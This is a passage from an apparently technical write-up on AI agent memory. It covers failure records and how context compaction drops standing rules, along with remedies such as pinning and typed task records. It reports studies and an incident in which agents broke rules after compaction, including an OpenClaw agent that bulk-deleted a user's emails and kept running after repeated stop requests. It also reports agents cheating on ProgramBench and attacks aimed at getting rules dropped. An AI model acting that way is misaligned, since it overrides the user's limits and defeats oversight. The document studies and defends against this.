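The harness should be stricter when retests cost more. The system that tested 100 epochs needed 6 to 52 minutes per experiment, and each experiment in the other system cost about 760 times as much. Chandran and colleagues let experiments fail in the cheaper system and automatically undid the changes, but in the more expensive one they added a second model that corrects the training code before it runs. They acknowledge that two systems are too few to establish a general rule, but the approach makes sense for rejected options too, because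 a long argument about whether to allow a ten-minute retest may take longer than running it.

### What a bank of negative knowledge contains

In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, Wang (2026) keeps failures in their own store. After an attempt, a separate "curator" agent reads the code and output and writes a short record of the attempt, its result, why it failed and what to try instead. Each record also has fixed categories for the failure's scope (local, limited to certain conditions, or general), the evidence against the method (from contradictory to inconclusive) and the recommended action (retry, change the method, narrow the claim or abandon the approach).

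Before its next experiment, the research agent must mark each record as adopted or rejected and explain why. This makes it harder to skip a record without comment, though an agent could still give a poor reason.

Wang tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 38 scientific coding tasks:

| What later attempts received | Tasks passed | Memory shown, in tokens | Total tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
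| Nothing, first attempt only | 12 | | |
| Nothing, fresh retry | 12 | | |
| One record of one failed attempt | 14 | 296 | 53,000 |
| Raw code and errors, three attempts in all | 17 | 1,109 | 56,000 |
| One record of three failed attempts | 18 | 795 | 101,000 |

The agent solved one more task with the record of three failures than with the raw feedback, but it was also allowed a fourth attempt. The record gave the agent less text to read, but the whole process used almost twice as many tokens because the curator had to write the record and the agent had to try again. The record would save tokens only if later agents reused it.

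A record of failed attempts helped in one task, where the agent had to predict one person's brain signals from another's. Three versions of a neural network all ran out of time. The curator recognised that all three needed too much computation for the available processor and recommended a simple linear regression. The next agent used it and passed.

Wang also built a bank of 58 records, 43 of them negative, from simulations of interacting waves. Agents then had three rounds for each of three new wave problems. They solved none without the bank, one with only the positive records, and all three with either the negative records alone or the full bank. On four problems from a different wave system, agents solved none without the bank and two with it.

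Wang attributes much of this to negative records that include a working alternative. In one problem, a wave front made the simulation unstable. According to the relevant record, a damping level safe for smooth waves would be far too weak. The record also included a level that worked, which the agent used to succeed in its second round. Wang argues that without this number, the record would have ruled out the weaker damping without showing the agent what to use instead.

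This explains that run well, but Wang did not test the same records with the alternatives removed. The name "negative record" is also somewhat misleading here, since the decisive part was a setting that worked. The result doesn't show that agents learn more from failures than from successes, because there were only three problems and almost three times as many negative records as positive ones.

Other evidence suggests that an alternative to a failed action is worth checking before it is stored. *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that, after an action fails, tries up to four small changes from the same starting point. It stores a change only if a test or other checker confirms an improvement. For example, a database query for people aged "at least 18" may wrongly use *age > 18*. The system tests *age >= 18* and stores both versions, their results and the condition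 that the correction applies only when the request includes 18 itself. Without that condition, an agent might apply the correction to a similar request for people "strictly above 18" and make that query wrong.

With one model and agent design, average scores across mathematics, coding, database queries and logic problems rose from 39.0 to 57.5. Removing the checks weakened the gains, and applying corrections to unsuitable cases could reverse them. The method needs a state it can copy or reset, which is easy for a database query but hard for a decision like D2 once customers are using the site.

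### Records that leave out the cause

A record of failure can also be useless. In *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), agents play visual puzzles through screenshots and mouse clicks. In one game, the agent moves screws between holes to release boards. If it fills the last free hole without releasing a board, it can't finish the level. The game doesn't announce this, but later moves stop working.

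The researchers took 24 failed attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, restarted each level and let the agent try again under three conditions: with no memory of the failure, with the history of the failed attempt, or with its own summary of the failure. It completed 0 of 24 levels in each condition, and 79% of the 72 retries ended in exactly the same dead end as before. Another 54 attempts by three models also failed.

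The 24 summaries, all from the third condition, help explain this. Every one attributed the failure to a problem with clicking or seeing the screen, such as a click that hadn't registered. None mentioned that the free holes had run out. Fifteen included an instruction for the next attempt to resume the failed plan, and none included a different plan.

This was partly a problem with the evidence, because the recorded history often ended before the final dead end, but earlier screens in several histories already showed the holes filling up. The test does show that agents can record a failure without learning from it, but it was too hard to distinguish a slightly useful memory from a useless one, since no condition produced any success within the 300-second limit.

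For R1, the equivalent would be "Tried cookies, login didn't work, check the browser settings". An agent reading that in June would start with the browser settings. Wang's separate curator may help, since it reads the results without having made the attempt, but it can also misidentify the cause. The agent can test a suspected cause by changing only that factor. If a 3 KB test session works in a cookie and a 5 KB one doesn't, the size limit is a much better explanation than the browser settings.

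### Deciding when to remind the agent

A good record helps only if it reaches the agent before the agent repeats the mistake. In *Remember When It Matters*, a study from Meta, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a second agent, the memory agent, to watch the acting agent and keep a bank of facts and past attempts, including failed commands and hypotheses that the evidence has ruled out. At each step, the memory agent reads the last eight messages, updates the bank, and either adds a short reminder to the acting agent's next input or stays silent. In the web shop, it could mention R1 when the acting agent starts writing code for cookies.

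Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 45.9% of 85 command-line tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent, up from 37.6%. With Opus 4.6 as the acting agent, the completion rate rose from 43.5% to 45.9%, a difference of two tasks. In one example, the memory agent noticed repeated failures to edit a file and suggested a workaround.

A comparison on 278 simulated customer-service tasks shows where the improvement came from. Sonnet 4.5 was the acting agent throughout:

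| Memory setup | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
| Memory agent that may stay silent | 61.2% |
| Memory agent that must always give a reminder | 61.5% |
| Whole memory bank shown at every step | 58.6% |
| Reminders without a memory bank | 60.8% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% |

(The study's main results give 61.8% for the full system.)

Most of the gain appeared even without a memory bank. A stronger model was watching a weaker one, and its advice may have helped even without stored memories. The option to stay silent made no clear difference. Wu and colleagues emphasise a different average, which gives airline, retail and telecom tasks equal weight. On that measure, the full system scored 64.3%, against 63.5% for constant reminders and 61.0% for reminders without a bank. These differences are small, and the study doesn't isolate the effect of remembering failed attempts.

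The arrangement also needs an extra call to a powerful model at every step, and the memory agent sometimes presents a guess with too much confidence. A project can get part of the benefit more cheaply by checking rejected options only when the agent is about to make a decision:

```python
def check_option(question, option):
    for r in rejected_records(question):
        if not covers(r.scope, option):   # a model judges this
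            continue
        if r.reopen_if():                 # a program tests this
            return "allow as a new proposal", r
        return "show the reason and ask for another option", r
    return "no earlier rejection", None
```

### Rejections that are too broad

A rejection can also do harm by blocking an option that would work. A wrongly rejected option produces no further evidence because nobody uses it, whereas a bad option in use keeps producing evidence against itself, such as slow page loads or failed tests. Counting successes and failures, as TEPA does, can't correct the mistake without new results.

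One noisy experiment is enough to cause this. Suppose an option truly improves a score by δ, and the result of each run varies randomly with standard deviation σ. If the agent runs the old and new options *n* times each and compares the averages, the probability that the better option looks worse is

$$P = \Phi\left(-\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2/n}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If δ equals σ, one run of each gives a 24% chance of rejecting the better option. Four runs of each reduce this to 8%. After a single run, the record should therefore say "inconclusive" and give the number of runs, even if the result looked bad. The agent can still prefer another option for now.

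Broad wording causes the same damage even without noise. Zhang and colleagues, who studied repeatedly revised notes, give the example of a lesson that a heat source may be necessary to change the state of a substance. Many such tasks require cooling, so the note can push an agent towards the wrong tool. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that broad lessons did more harm outside their original setting than specific ones. Some harmful lessons stated a valid rule too broadly, and narrowing it could reduce the harm while keeping the benefit. The paper proposes testing a new lesson on similar cases, on cases just outside its intended scope and on old cases before storing it permanently. For R1, one test would be to check whether it wrongly blocks a cookie for the language setting.

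An agent can read a rejection with a precise scope and still infer a wider rule from it. *The Memory Trap* (2026) distinguishes this error from writing a note too broadly, for example by recording a user's "go ahead, no need to check with me" as a general rule against asking for confirmation. The harness should therefore show the scope and reason together with the rejection, so that the agent has less to infer.

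An agent can also keep the evidence and write the rule again each time. The system in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) can compare several failed runs with a successful one to produce temporary advice on what to avoid. After the next attempt, it discards the advice and stores only the new run and its outcome. A mistaken rule therefore doesn't stay in memory as a rule, although its effects remain in the recorded run. This method suits repeated tasks with many logged attempts. R1 rests on one measurement and one limit, so working out the rule again would add little.

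### Does mentioning an option make it more tempting?

Telling an agent not to use cookies also puts the word "cookies" in its context. There is evidence that this can backfire, though most of it concerns words and topics. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) reported that mentioning a topic in a prompt made models more likely to bring it up, even when the prompt told them not to. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) found that telling models to avoid a concept made it more accessible to them immediately afterwards. The effect grew when longer or meaningful text followed the instruction, but repetition helped the models suppress the concept.

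*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) looked at cases in which models used a word they had been told not to use. In just over a quarter of them, naming the word had raised its probability. In the rest, the instruction had lowered the probability too little or hardly changed it. The study suggests that leaving the word out of the instruction should prevent some failures, but it doesn't systematically test other wordings.

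The closest evidence on failed designs comes from *Contextual Drag* (2026). When the context contained a wrong solution, reasoning models tended to make structurally similar errors, even if they were explicitly told in the prompt that it was wrong. Additional training and cleaning up the context reduced the effect but didn't bring performance back to its level without the wrong solution.

None of these studies tests whether a short record like R1 makes an agent more likely to choose the rejected option. Wang's agents improved when they read records that named failed methods, so mentioning a failed method is not always harmful. Those records were short, explained the failure and recommended an alternative, whereas the wrong solutions in *Contextual Drag* gave the models faulty reasoning to follow.

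It is therefore safer to keep failed code and long transcripts out of the context and show only the reason. When the agent starts looking for a new place to store login sessions, the harness can show the note "Login sessions are between 5 KB and 11 KB, so choose storage that can hold them." This note doesn't mention cookies, and it also rules out any other storage that is too small. If the agent proposes cookies anyway, the harness can show R1 in full, since the idea is already in the context.

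## What compaction removes from an agent's instructions and decisions

A rule or reminder helps the agent only while it is in its context. Compaction can remove it mid-session, even if the memory store still holds it.

### Compaction step by step

1. *Trigger.* The harness tracks the length of the history and compacts it when it nears the model's limit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write this condition as

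$$\ell(H) \geq \alpha L_{\max}$$

where $\ell(H)$ is the length of the history in tokens, $L_{\max}$ is the limit and $\alpha$ is a fraction such as 0.8.

2. *Summarising prompt.* The harness sends the history to a model, often the one doing the work, and asks for a summary.
3. *Replacement.* The harness removes the old messages and puts the summary in their place. The system message, which carries the operator's fixed instructions, usually stays as it was.
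4. *Continuation.* The model receives the summary and the next message, and carries on. It can't see what the summary left out. The next compaction summarises this summary along with the newer messages, so a lost rule returns only if somebody repeats it or the agent reads it again somewhere.

Summarising prompts differ in what they cover. Anthropic's default prompt covers anything that would help to continue the task, such as its state and next steps, but doesn't mention rules. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, uses a prompt with fixed headings, including one for constraints and preferences. The prompt in OpenCode, a coding agent, covers user constraints that should persist, as well as important technical decisions and the reasons for them. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) used OpenCode's agent and this prompt for the main tests in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*.

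### Two losses in the web shop

Suppose the agent chooses Postgres on 10 June and starts the move in the same session. The harness puts C1 and R1 into the context early on. Hours of code and test output follow, and then the harness compacts the context.

| Before compaction | In the summary |
|---|---|
| Move login sessions to Postgres, because the plan no longer includes Redis | "Goal: move login sessions from Redis to Postgres" |
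| The new code is written, but two tests fail | "New code written, two tests failing" |
| Never change the production database without approval (C1) | |
| Cookies rejected: login sessions are 5 KB to 11 KB, and the limit is 4 KB (R1) | "Considered cookies" |
| Next: ask for approval, then add a table to the production database | "Next: add a table to the production database" |

This summary omits C1, and the next step is now the action that C1 forbids without approval. An agent could still finish the job from the summary, since every line in it is true.

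R1 has lost its verdict, its reason and its scope. If Postgres turns out to be slow that evening, the agent may treat cookies as an option that hasn't been fully explored. Even "rejected cookies" would leave out too much, because the agent would need the 4 KB limit to know whether to reconsider cookies for smaller login sessions.

Both records are still in the memory store, so a new session can load C1 again. In the current session, nothing in the agent's context would lead it to search for the missing rule. If a developer had typed the rule only into the conversation, there would be no other copy to load.

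The three studies measure the first kind of loss but not the second. Salle and colleagues asked for decisions and reasons in their summarising prompt, but checked the summaries only for rules. When they examined real coding sessions, they excluded anything that only the agent had stated, so R1 would not have counted. The nearest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that repeated rewriting tends to strip lessons of the conditions under which they apply. Researchers could test the second kind of loss directly by planting rejected options in long sessions and checking separately whether the summary keeps the option, the verdict, the reason and the scope.

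### Why goals survive and rules don't

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task. The agent can continue without C1, but it needs C1 to do the task correctly.

Goals are also easier to see in an agent's work than rules are. The move to Postgres shows up in the code, the tests and most of the agent's messages, so a summary that omitted it would be obviously incomplete. But a prohibition that the agent obeys leaves no trace, so a hundred steps in which the agent didn't touch the production database look the same whether or not C1 exists.

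Summaries may also be more likely to lose a constraint the further it is from the summarising prompt. That prompt comes at the end of a session, while standing rules often come at the start. When Wang and colleagues inserted constraints at different points in long histories, the summaries usually kept more of the later ones. Wording also had some effect. With the open model gpt-oss-120b and Anthropic's prompt, summaries kept 9.1% of constraints stated plainly and 22.0% of those introduced as important.

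Summaries can still lose many rules when the prompt asks the summariser to keep them, as Salle and colleagues' prompt did. Wang and colleagues added a more forceful request to Anthropic's prompt, telling the model to state every lasting constraint with its details. Summaries of long chats then kept more constraints, but still fewer than 40%.

### Three rules over a long run

Salle and colleagues measured the loss of instructions during compaction on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent has to rebuild an existing program from scratch. The agent receives three rules against cheating only once: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Another model checked which of these rules each compaction summary still contained. Its judgments agreed well with a person's on 110 summaries, and in most disagreements the model counted a rule as present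 when the person did not.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules missing from an average summary | 0.51 | 1.76 | 2.73 |
| Summaries missing at least one rule | 43% | 90% | 99% |
| Summaries missing all three rules | 0% | 25% | 80% |

These figures count every rule missing from a summary, including rules lost in earlier compactions. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries were missing an average of 2.73 of the three rules.

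Across the three models, an average of 0.92 rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth, 2.41 after the fifteenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth.

#### Why so many rules outlast ten compactions

After the first compaction, 2.08 of the three rules remained, or 69%. If every rule had this same chance of surviving each compaction, independently of what happened before, the share left after *n* compactions would be

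$$\left(\frac{3 - 0.92}{3}\right)^n \approx 0.69^n$$

| Compaction | Share predicted | Share observed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 69% | 69% |
| Tenth | 3% | 36% |
| Fifteenth | 0.4% | 20% |
| Thirtieth | Under 0.01% | 12% |

Far more rules remained than this calculation predicts, so the chance of loss at each compaction isn't the same for every rule. The most likely explanation is that models and runs differ. In an invented example, 40% of the rules belong to runs whose summaries keep each rule 99% of the time, and 60% to runs whose summaries keep it 49% of the time. After one compaction 69% of the rules remain, and after ten 36% do, which matches both observations. Nearly all the rules left after ten compactions are in the runs with the 99% rate. The averages for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex suggest differences of this kind.

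A rule that survives one compaction may also be more likely to survive the next, because it is then near the top of a short summary, perhaps under a heading for instructions, where the next summariser can easily copy it. A lost rule could return if the agent had written it into a project file and later reread that file.

The invented example predicts 30% at the thirtieth compaction, well above the observed 12%. A likely reason is that the models don't compact equally often. In the tests with the lowest threshold, averaged over all benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about 5 times per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28. The later averages therefore probably include few runs by Opus 4.6, which keeps rules best. Part of the rise from 0.92 to 2.65 may come from this change in which runs remain rather than from further loss within a run.

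The pooled curve is a poor forecast for a single project. An agent that summarizes like GPT-5.3-Codex will probably lose its rules at once, while one that summarizes like Opus 4.6 may keep most of them for a long time.

#### Why test scores don't reveal the loss

Salle and colleagues varied how early compaction began and found no measurable effect on the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with earlier compaction on one benchmark and, less clearly, on another.

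The benchmarks have a fixed goal, and the agent's work stays on disk, so after a compaction the agent can recover most of what it needs by rereading its files. But it can't recover a rule that no file contains. A developer who checks only whether the tests pass would therefore not notice that the summary omitted C1.

### What real users lost

The same study examined 44 real coding sessions from the public SWE-chat collection, in which people worked with Claude Code. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated and still applied when compaction began, and a judge checked whether the next summary preserved each one. The summaries kept 81% of them.

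Loss rates differed sharply by kind of instruction. Feature requirements, which describe what to build, disappeared 6.2% of the time. Process instructions, such as "pause for review between phases", disappeared 35.9% of the time, and scope exclusions, which limit what the agent may do or change, disappeared 36.8% of the time. C1 is partly a process instruction and partly a scope exclusion, since it requires a step before any change and limits what the agent may change.

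The exact rates are uncertain because some categories are small, such as process instructions, with only 39 in the sample. A second judge from another company found an overall loss of 24.5%, compared with the first judge's 19%. Both found the smallest loss among feature requirements and much higher losses among process instructions and exclusions, so the pattern doesn't depend on one judge.

### Reconciling 81% with 17%

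Wang and colleagues report a much worse figure for *side constraints*, which are instructions that govern how an agent does a task and stay in force afterwards. Removing one doesn't change the task itself. The team inserted these constraints into histories of chats, tool use and online research, mostly about 100,000 tokens long, and compacted the histories in several ways. On average, only 17% of the constraints survived.

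The 17% average combines very different methods. One kept only the five most recent turns, and another deleted words that a small classifier labeled unimportant. Both lost almost every constraint placed at the start. GPT-5.4 mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. A separate table lists lower averages of 11.6% for tool use, 5.4% for research and 1.1% for chats, so the 17% presumably includes GPT-5.4 mini's better results.

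The study differs from the one on real sessions in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Real sessions | Inserted constraints |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Any constraint, including what to build | Only rules and preferences about how to do the task |
| Who summarises | Claude Code | Mostly open models, plus two methods that write no summary |
| Position | Wherever the user stated it | The first user message, in the main test |
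| Relation to recent work | Still applies to the current task | May have nothing to do with it |
| What the judge accepts | A statement or clear implication | A recognisable statement of the instruction |
| Share kept | 81% | 17% |

The choice of constraints explains part of the gap. Feature requirements make up more than a third of the constraints in the real sessions, and compaction usually keeps them. Without them, the share of constraints kept falls from 81% to about 74%. For process instructions alone it is 64%, which is still far above 17%.

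Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that were already in real bug reports and feature requests, using recordings of coding agents working on those reports and requests. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints, although the agents had sometimes restated them as they worked. Artificial insertion alone therefore doesn't explain the rest of the losses.

History length is a stronger candidate explanation. In the tool-use histories, about 90% of constraints survived at a length of 10,000 tokens, and the share fell steadily as the history grew. The summariser and the strictness of the judge probably matter too, but neither study ran both sets of constraints through the same summariser and judge, so their separate effects are unknown.

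The real sessions are the better guide for the web shop, because they involve a working coding agent and rules that still apply. On that evidence, C1 would have roughly a one-in-three chance of disappearing at a compaction. A weaker summariser working on a longer history could be much more likely to drop it.

### Does losing a rule lead to breaking it?

A missing rule does no harm if the situation it covers never arises. An agent may also have broken the rule before any compaction.

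*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* reports in its main text that cheating starts before the first compaction, but in the more detailed analysis in its appendix, this depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 runs. In 10 of them it did so before the first compaction, usually within about the first 30 of some 1,400 steps, so compaction can't explain those cases. GPT-5.4 broke a rule before the first compaction in only 1 of its 11 rule-breaking runs, and GPT-5.3-Codex in none of its 10. In most of the remaining runs, these two models broke a rule after a summary that no longer stated it. However, their summaries nearly always lacked most of the rules, so this timing would be likely even if losing the rules had no effect.

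Salle and colleagues therefore compared what happened between one compaction and the next, leaving out runs that had already broken a rule. Agents broke a rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) when it was missing from the latest summary, and in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) when it was still stated there. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.33). In the real sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 lost constraints that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%), which could also be chance. The study doesn't show that losing a rule causes violations, but it recorded too few violations to rule this out.

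#### When the next request conflicts with the rule

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested the situation in which a lost rule should matter most. Each session begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After many harmless steps, the user makes a request that the agent can't carry out without breaking the rule, such as sending a contract draft to an outside lawyer. A program checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden action. There were nine such tasks and seven models:

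| Model | Violations with no rule given | With the rule in view | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

The main experiment's 1,323 episodes cover seven conditions, including attacks and a defence, so each overall figure in the table rests on 189 episodes and each model's figure on 27. For DeepSeek and Kimi, violations were more common after compaction than when there had never been a rule. Chen suggests that the summary makes the forbidden request look like ordinary unfinished work, but with so few episodes the difference may be due to chance.

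In tests of five models, Chen had a judge check whether each summary still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. These episodes include attempts by an attacker to get the rule removed. This comparison alone doesn't prove that the missing rule caused the violations, because summaries that kept the rule may also have been better in other ways.

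A smaller experiment with GLM-5.1 addresses that objection. The agent committed violations 60% of the time when its summary omitted the rule, and none when Chen restored the rule to the same summary. It also committed none when it saw the whole history of 5,900 tokens, so the length of the conversation wasn't the cause. This is good evidence that omitting the rule caused the violations. It doesn't contradict the ProgramBench result, because an agent rebuilding a program rarely has to choose between its next step and the ban on internet use, whereas Chen's agents faced such a choice immediately.

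#### Who writes the summary

Chen also had each of three models continue from summaries written by each of the others. The table gives the share of violations on five company rules, with 15 episodes per cell.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good result in the main test came from its own summaries. When GLM continued from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule in more than half of the episodes.

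The summariser affects violations more than the acting model does, but both matter. Averaged across the table, violation rates range from 9% to 60% depending on the summariser, and from 29% to 55% depending on the acting model. Claude, for example, was much more cautious than DeepSeek when both continued from DeepSeek's summaries, so Chen's conclusion that only the summariser drives the failure is too strong. A harness that uses a cheaper model for summaries should test whether that model preserves rules as well as task progress.

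#### Company rules and safety norms

Compaction raised violations of soft rules by 50 percentage points and violations of hard safety norms by 6. Soft rules exist only because an organisation chose them, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write in English. Hard safety norms include not revealing a customer's social security number. Models often refuse requests to break these norms even without a written rule, so losing the rule changes little. The smaller increase therefore doesn't show that summaries preserve safety norms better.

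C1 falls between the two. In one of Chen's hard tasks, the agent is told to drop a table from a production database, and compaction raised violations by only 14 points. Adding a table is routine work that no model would refuse on principle. Doing it without asking is wrong only because of the shop's own rule, so C1 probably has as little protection as the spending limit.

#### How tight the summaries were

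Chen set a tight word limit for the summaries so that keeping the rule meant leaving out other content. With a 300-word limit, 88% of rules survived and agents committed violations in 7% of episodes. With a 15-word limit, 23% of rules survived and violations rose to 28% of episodes.

Real coding agents have more room for summaries. The ones Cim and colleagues measured ran to roughly 2,900 tokens, so the 30% is not an estimate of how often a deployed agent breaks its rules after compaction. But Chen's histories were short, and Wang and colleagues found that longer histories lost more constraints even though the summaries stayed about the same length.

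Repeated compaction increases violations further. In another of Chen's tests, they rose from zero with no compaction to 78% after four rounds. Compaction left the system message untouched, so it had no effect on a rule placed there. When the same rule came as a user instruction, a memory entry or a tool's output, violations rose by between 33 and 50 points. C1 reaches the web shop's agent as a memory entry.

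### An inbox in February 2026

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, used OpenClaw to sort her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". According to Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026), this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. When she used the agent on her real inbox, it began deleting emails in bulk.

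In a screenshot described by Willison (2026), Yue asks the agent what it is doing and then sends three messages telling it to stop, within about three minutes, but it keeps running commands. She couldn't halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer. According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which "lost my original instruction".

Her explanation fits the change from a small inbox to a large one, and a re-enactment by Wang and colleagues shows that the mechanism can produce this result. They gave gpt-oss-120b a simulated inbox and almost the same instruction, then compacted the history at 100,000 tokens with the summarising prompt that OpenClaw uses. They then told the agent to continue, but did not authorise any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 sessions afterwards.

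The agent deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of them the summary had dropped the instruction. It deleted emails in 37% of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing and in 8% of those where it survived. Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The summaries may also have changed the request itself. In one published example, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional and spam emails.

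The re-enactment shows only what could have happened. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said she had deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed something. A remaining instruction of this kind could have encouraged the agent to act without asking.

The failure of her requests to stop is also hard to explain by compaction, since she sent them after the deletions had begun. The harness may not have passed them to the model while it was busy, or the model may have received them and kept deleting. Either would be a separate fault from losing the original instruction.

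Landymore reports in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* that when Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. This reply is weak evidence against her explanation that compaction removed the instruction, because her question mentioned the instruction and a model can say it remembers something it has only just read. A copy of the summary in the agent's context during the deletions would settle the matter, but these accounts don't include one.

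The agent also told Yue that it had written the approval requirement into its memory as a hard rule. That stores the rule outside the conversation, but in another long session it will help only if the harness puts it back into the context after each compaction.

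## Keeping constraints and decision status through compaction

The most direct remedy is pinning, in which the harness exempts a rule from compaction and reinserts it verbatim each time it compacts the context. C1 then no longer depends on what the summariser keeps.

### Pinning a rule

Chen added pinning to the tests in which a user's request conflicts with an earlier rule. The harness copied the rule into a protected buffer, reinserted it after every compaction and checked that the new context still contained it. Compaction alone had raised violations from 0% to 30%. Pinning brought them back to 0% for all seven models, and they stayed at 0% when the context included hostile text meant to get the rule dropped. The pinned text was about 47 tokens long, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

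To test whether a pinned rule makes agents refuse too much, Chen gave three models permitted versions of the forbidden requests, such as emailing a colleague inside the company or running a read-only query on the production database. Agents completed 99% of these actions with the rule pinned, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full, uncompacted history. Chen thinks an explicit pinned rule makes it easier to separate permitted from forbidden actions. The pinned runs also had a shorter context, which may have helped.

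Two simpler measures worked as well in these tests, but each has a limitation. Putting the rule in the system message kept violations at 0%, but only the operator can write there. Keeping the oldest turn of the conversation along with the newest ones also gave 0%, because all of Chen's sessions began with the rule. This would not protect a rule that a developer adds in the third hour. A prompt that told the model to treat outside text as data did not help (43% violations, against 40% without it), since it can't restore a rule that the summary has already dropped.

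Chen limits pinning to rules that somebody can quote. If a developer has twice undone the agent's changes to the checkout page, the agent might infer that it should leave the page alone, but that rule can't be pinned until somebody writes it down. Agents still obeyed the relevant rule when Chen pinned it among 15 others. A project with 200 rules of this length would add about 9,400 tokens to every context, and the experiment doesn't show that an agent would follow all of them.

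### What current products keep

| Product | Kept word for word | Replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Recent turns, if the developer chooses | Older turns, by a summary |
| Claude Code | Rules in the project's main CLAUDE.md file | Rules that load with particular folders or files |
| OpenAI's API | The user's messages | The agent's messages, tool calls and tool results, by one encrypted item |

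Anthropic's *Compaction overview* advises developers to write their own summarising prompt if the default summary drops something that a later turn needs. The new prompt replaces the default one, so a developer who writes only "keep all constraints" loses the default request for the task's state and next steps. The overview does not guarantee that standing rules survive under either prompt.

In its Claude Code documentation, Anthropic says that instructions in a subfolder's CLAUDE.md file enter the message history when Claude opens a file in that subfolder. Compaction removes them when it summarises that history. Anthropic advises moving any rule that must persist to the CLAUDE.md file in the project's root folder. If C1 were in the database folder's CLAUDE.md file, it would disappear at the next compaction and come back when Claude next opened a file in that folder. Running a command that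 changes the database directly might not bring it back.

According to OpenAI's guide, the encrypted item carries forward "key prior state and reasoning". The detail about user messages comes from OpenAI documentation quoted in a forum thread, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*. Vercel's *OpenAI Responses Compaction with AI Gateway* describes the same arrangement.

Keeping user messages protects a developer's typed rules much better than summarizing those messages would. It does less for the web shop, where C1, D2 and R1 come from the memory store. If the agent fetched them with a tool, they are now inside an item that nobody can inspect.

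### A task record outside the transcript

Decisions and rejected options need protection during compaction, just as rules do. A typed task record can preserve all three. It is a short document, stored outside the conversation, with fixed sections for active constraints, current decisions, rejected options with their reasons, and open questions. After each compaction, the harness builds the new context from this record, then adds the summary and the most recent messages. The summariser only has to describe the work in progress, which summaries usually keep.

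Suppose the harness compacts the move to Postgres on 11 June. The agent should then receive this:

```text
TASK RECORD (built by the harness from the memory store, 11 June)

Active constraints
  C1  Never change the production database without approval.
      In force since 3 March. Only a developer can cancel it.

Current decisions
  D2  Keep login sessions in Postgres, the production database.
      Since 10 June, because the hosting plan no longer includes Redis.

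Rejected options
  R1  Keep whole login sessions in browser cookies. Rejected 5 March
      because the sessions take up 5 to 11 KB and the cookie limit is 4 KB.
      Reopen if the largest login session is below 4 KB.

Open questions
  Has a developer approved the new table for D2? No approval on record.
  Where are session timeouts set now? N1 needs verification.

History, not for current work
  D1  Login sessions were in Redis from 3 March to 10 June. See D2.

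WORK SUMMARY (written by the model; cannot set rules or grant approval)
  New login-session code written. Two tests failing.
  Next: fix the tests, then ask a developer to approve the table.
```

This is roughly 300 tokens. Adding a table, the step that C1 governs, now appears with C1 and the missing approval. R1 keeps its reason and scope.

D1 gets a line because the agent is replacing code full of Redis calls and may not know what they are for. The line describes a past state and leaves out the original wording, "Keep login sessions in Redis", which reads like an instruction. An agent working on the shop's colour scheme wouldn't need the line. The tests in *What Should an Agent Forget?* support keeping old facts in storage but mostly out of the context. Removing the forgetting step from the paper's system lowered its scores more than removing any other part, on all three sets of tests.

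The record can be out of date when compaction runs. If the agent had settled on Postgres in conversation but not yet saved D2, the harness would present D1 as the current decision. That could mislead the agent more than a vague summary would, because the record looks official. The harness should therefore prompt the agent for unsaved decisions and store them before each compaction. This takes another model call, and the model can still miss a decision.

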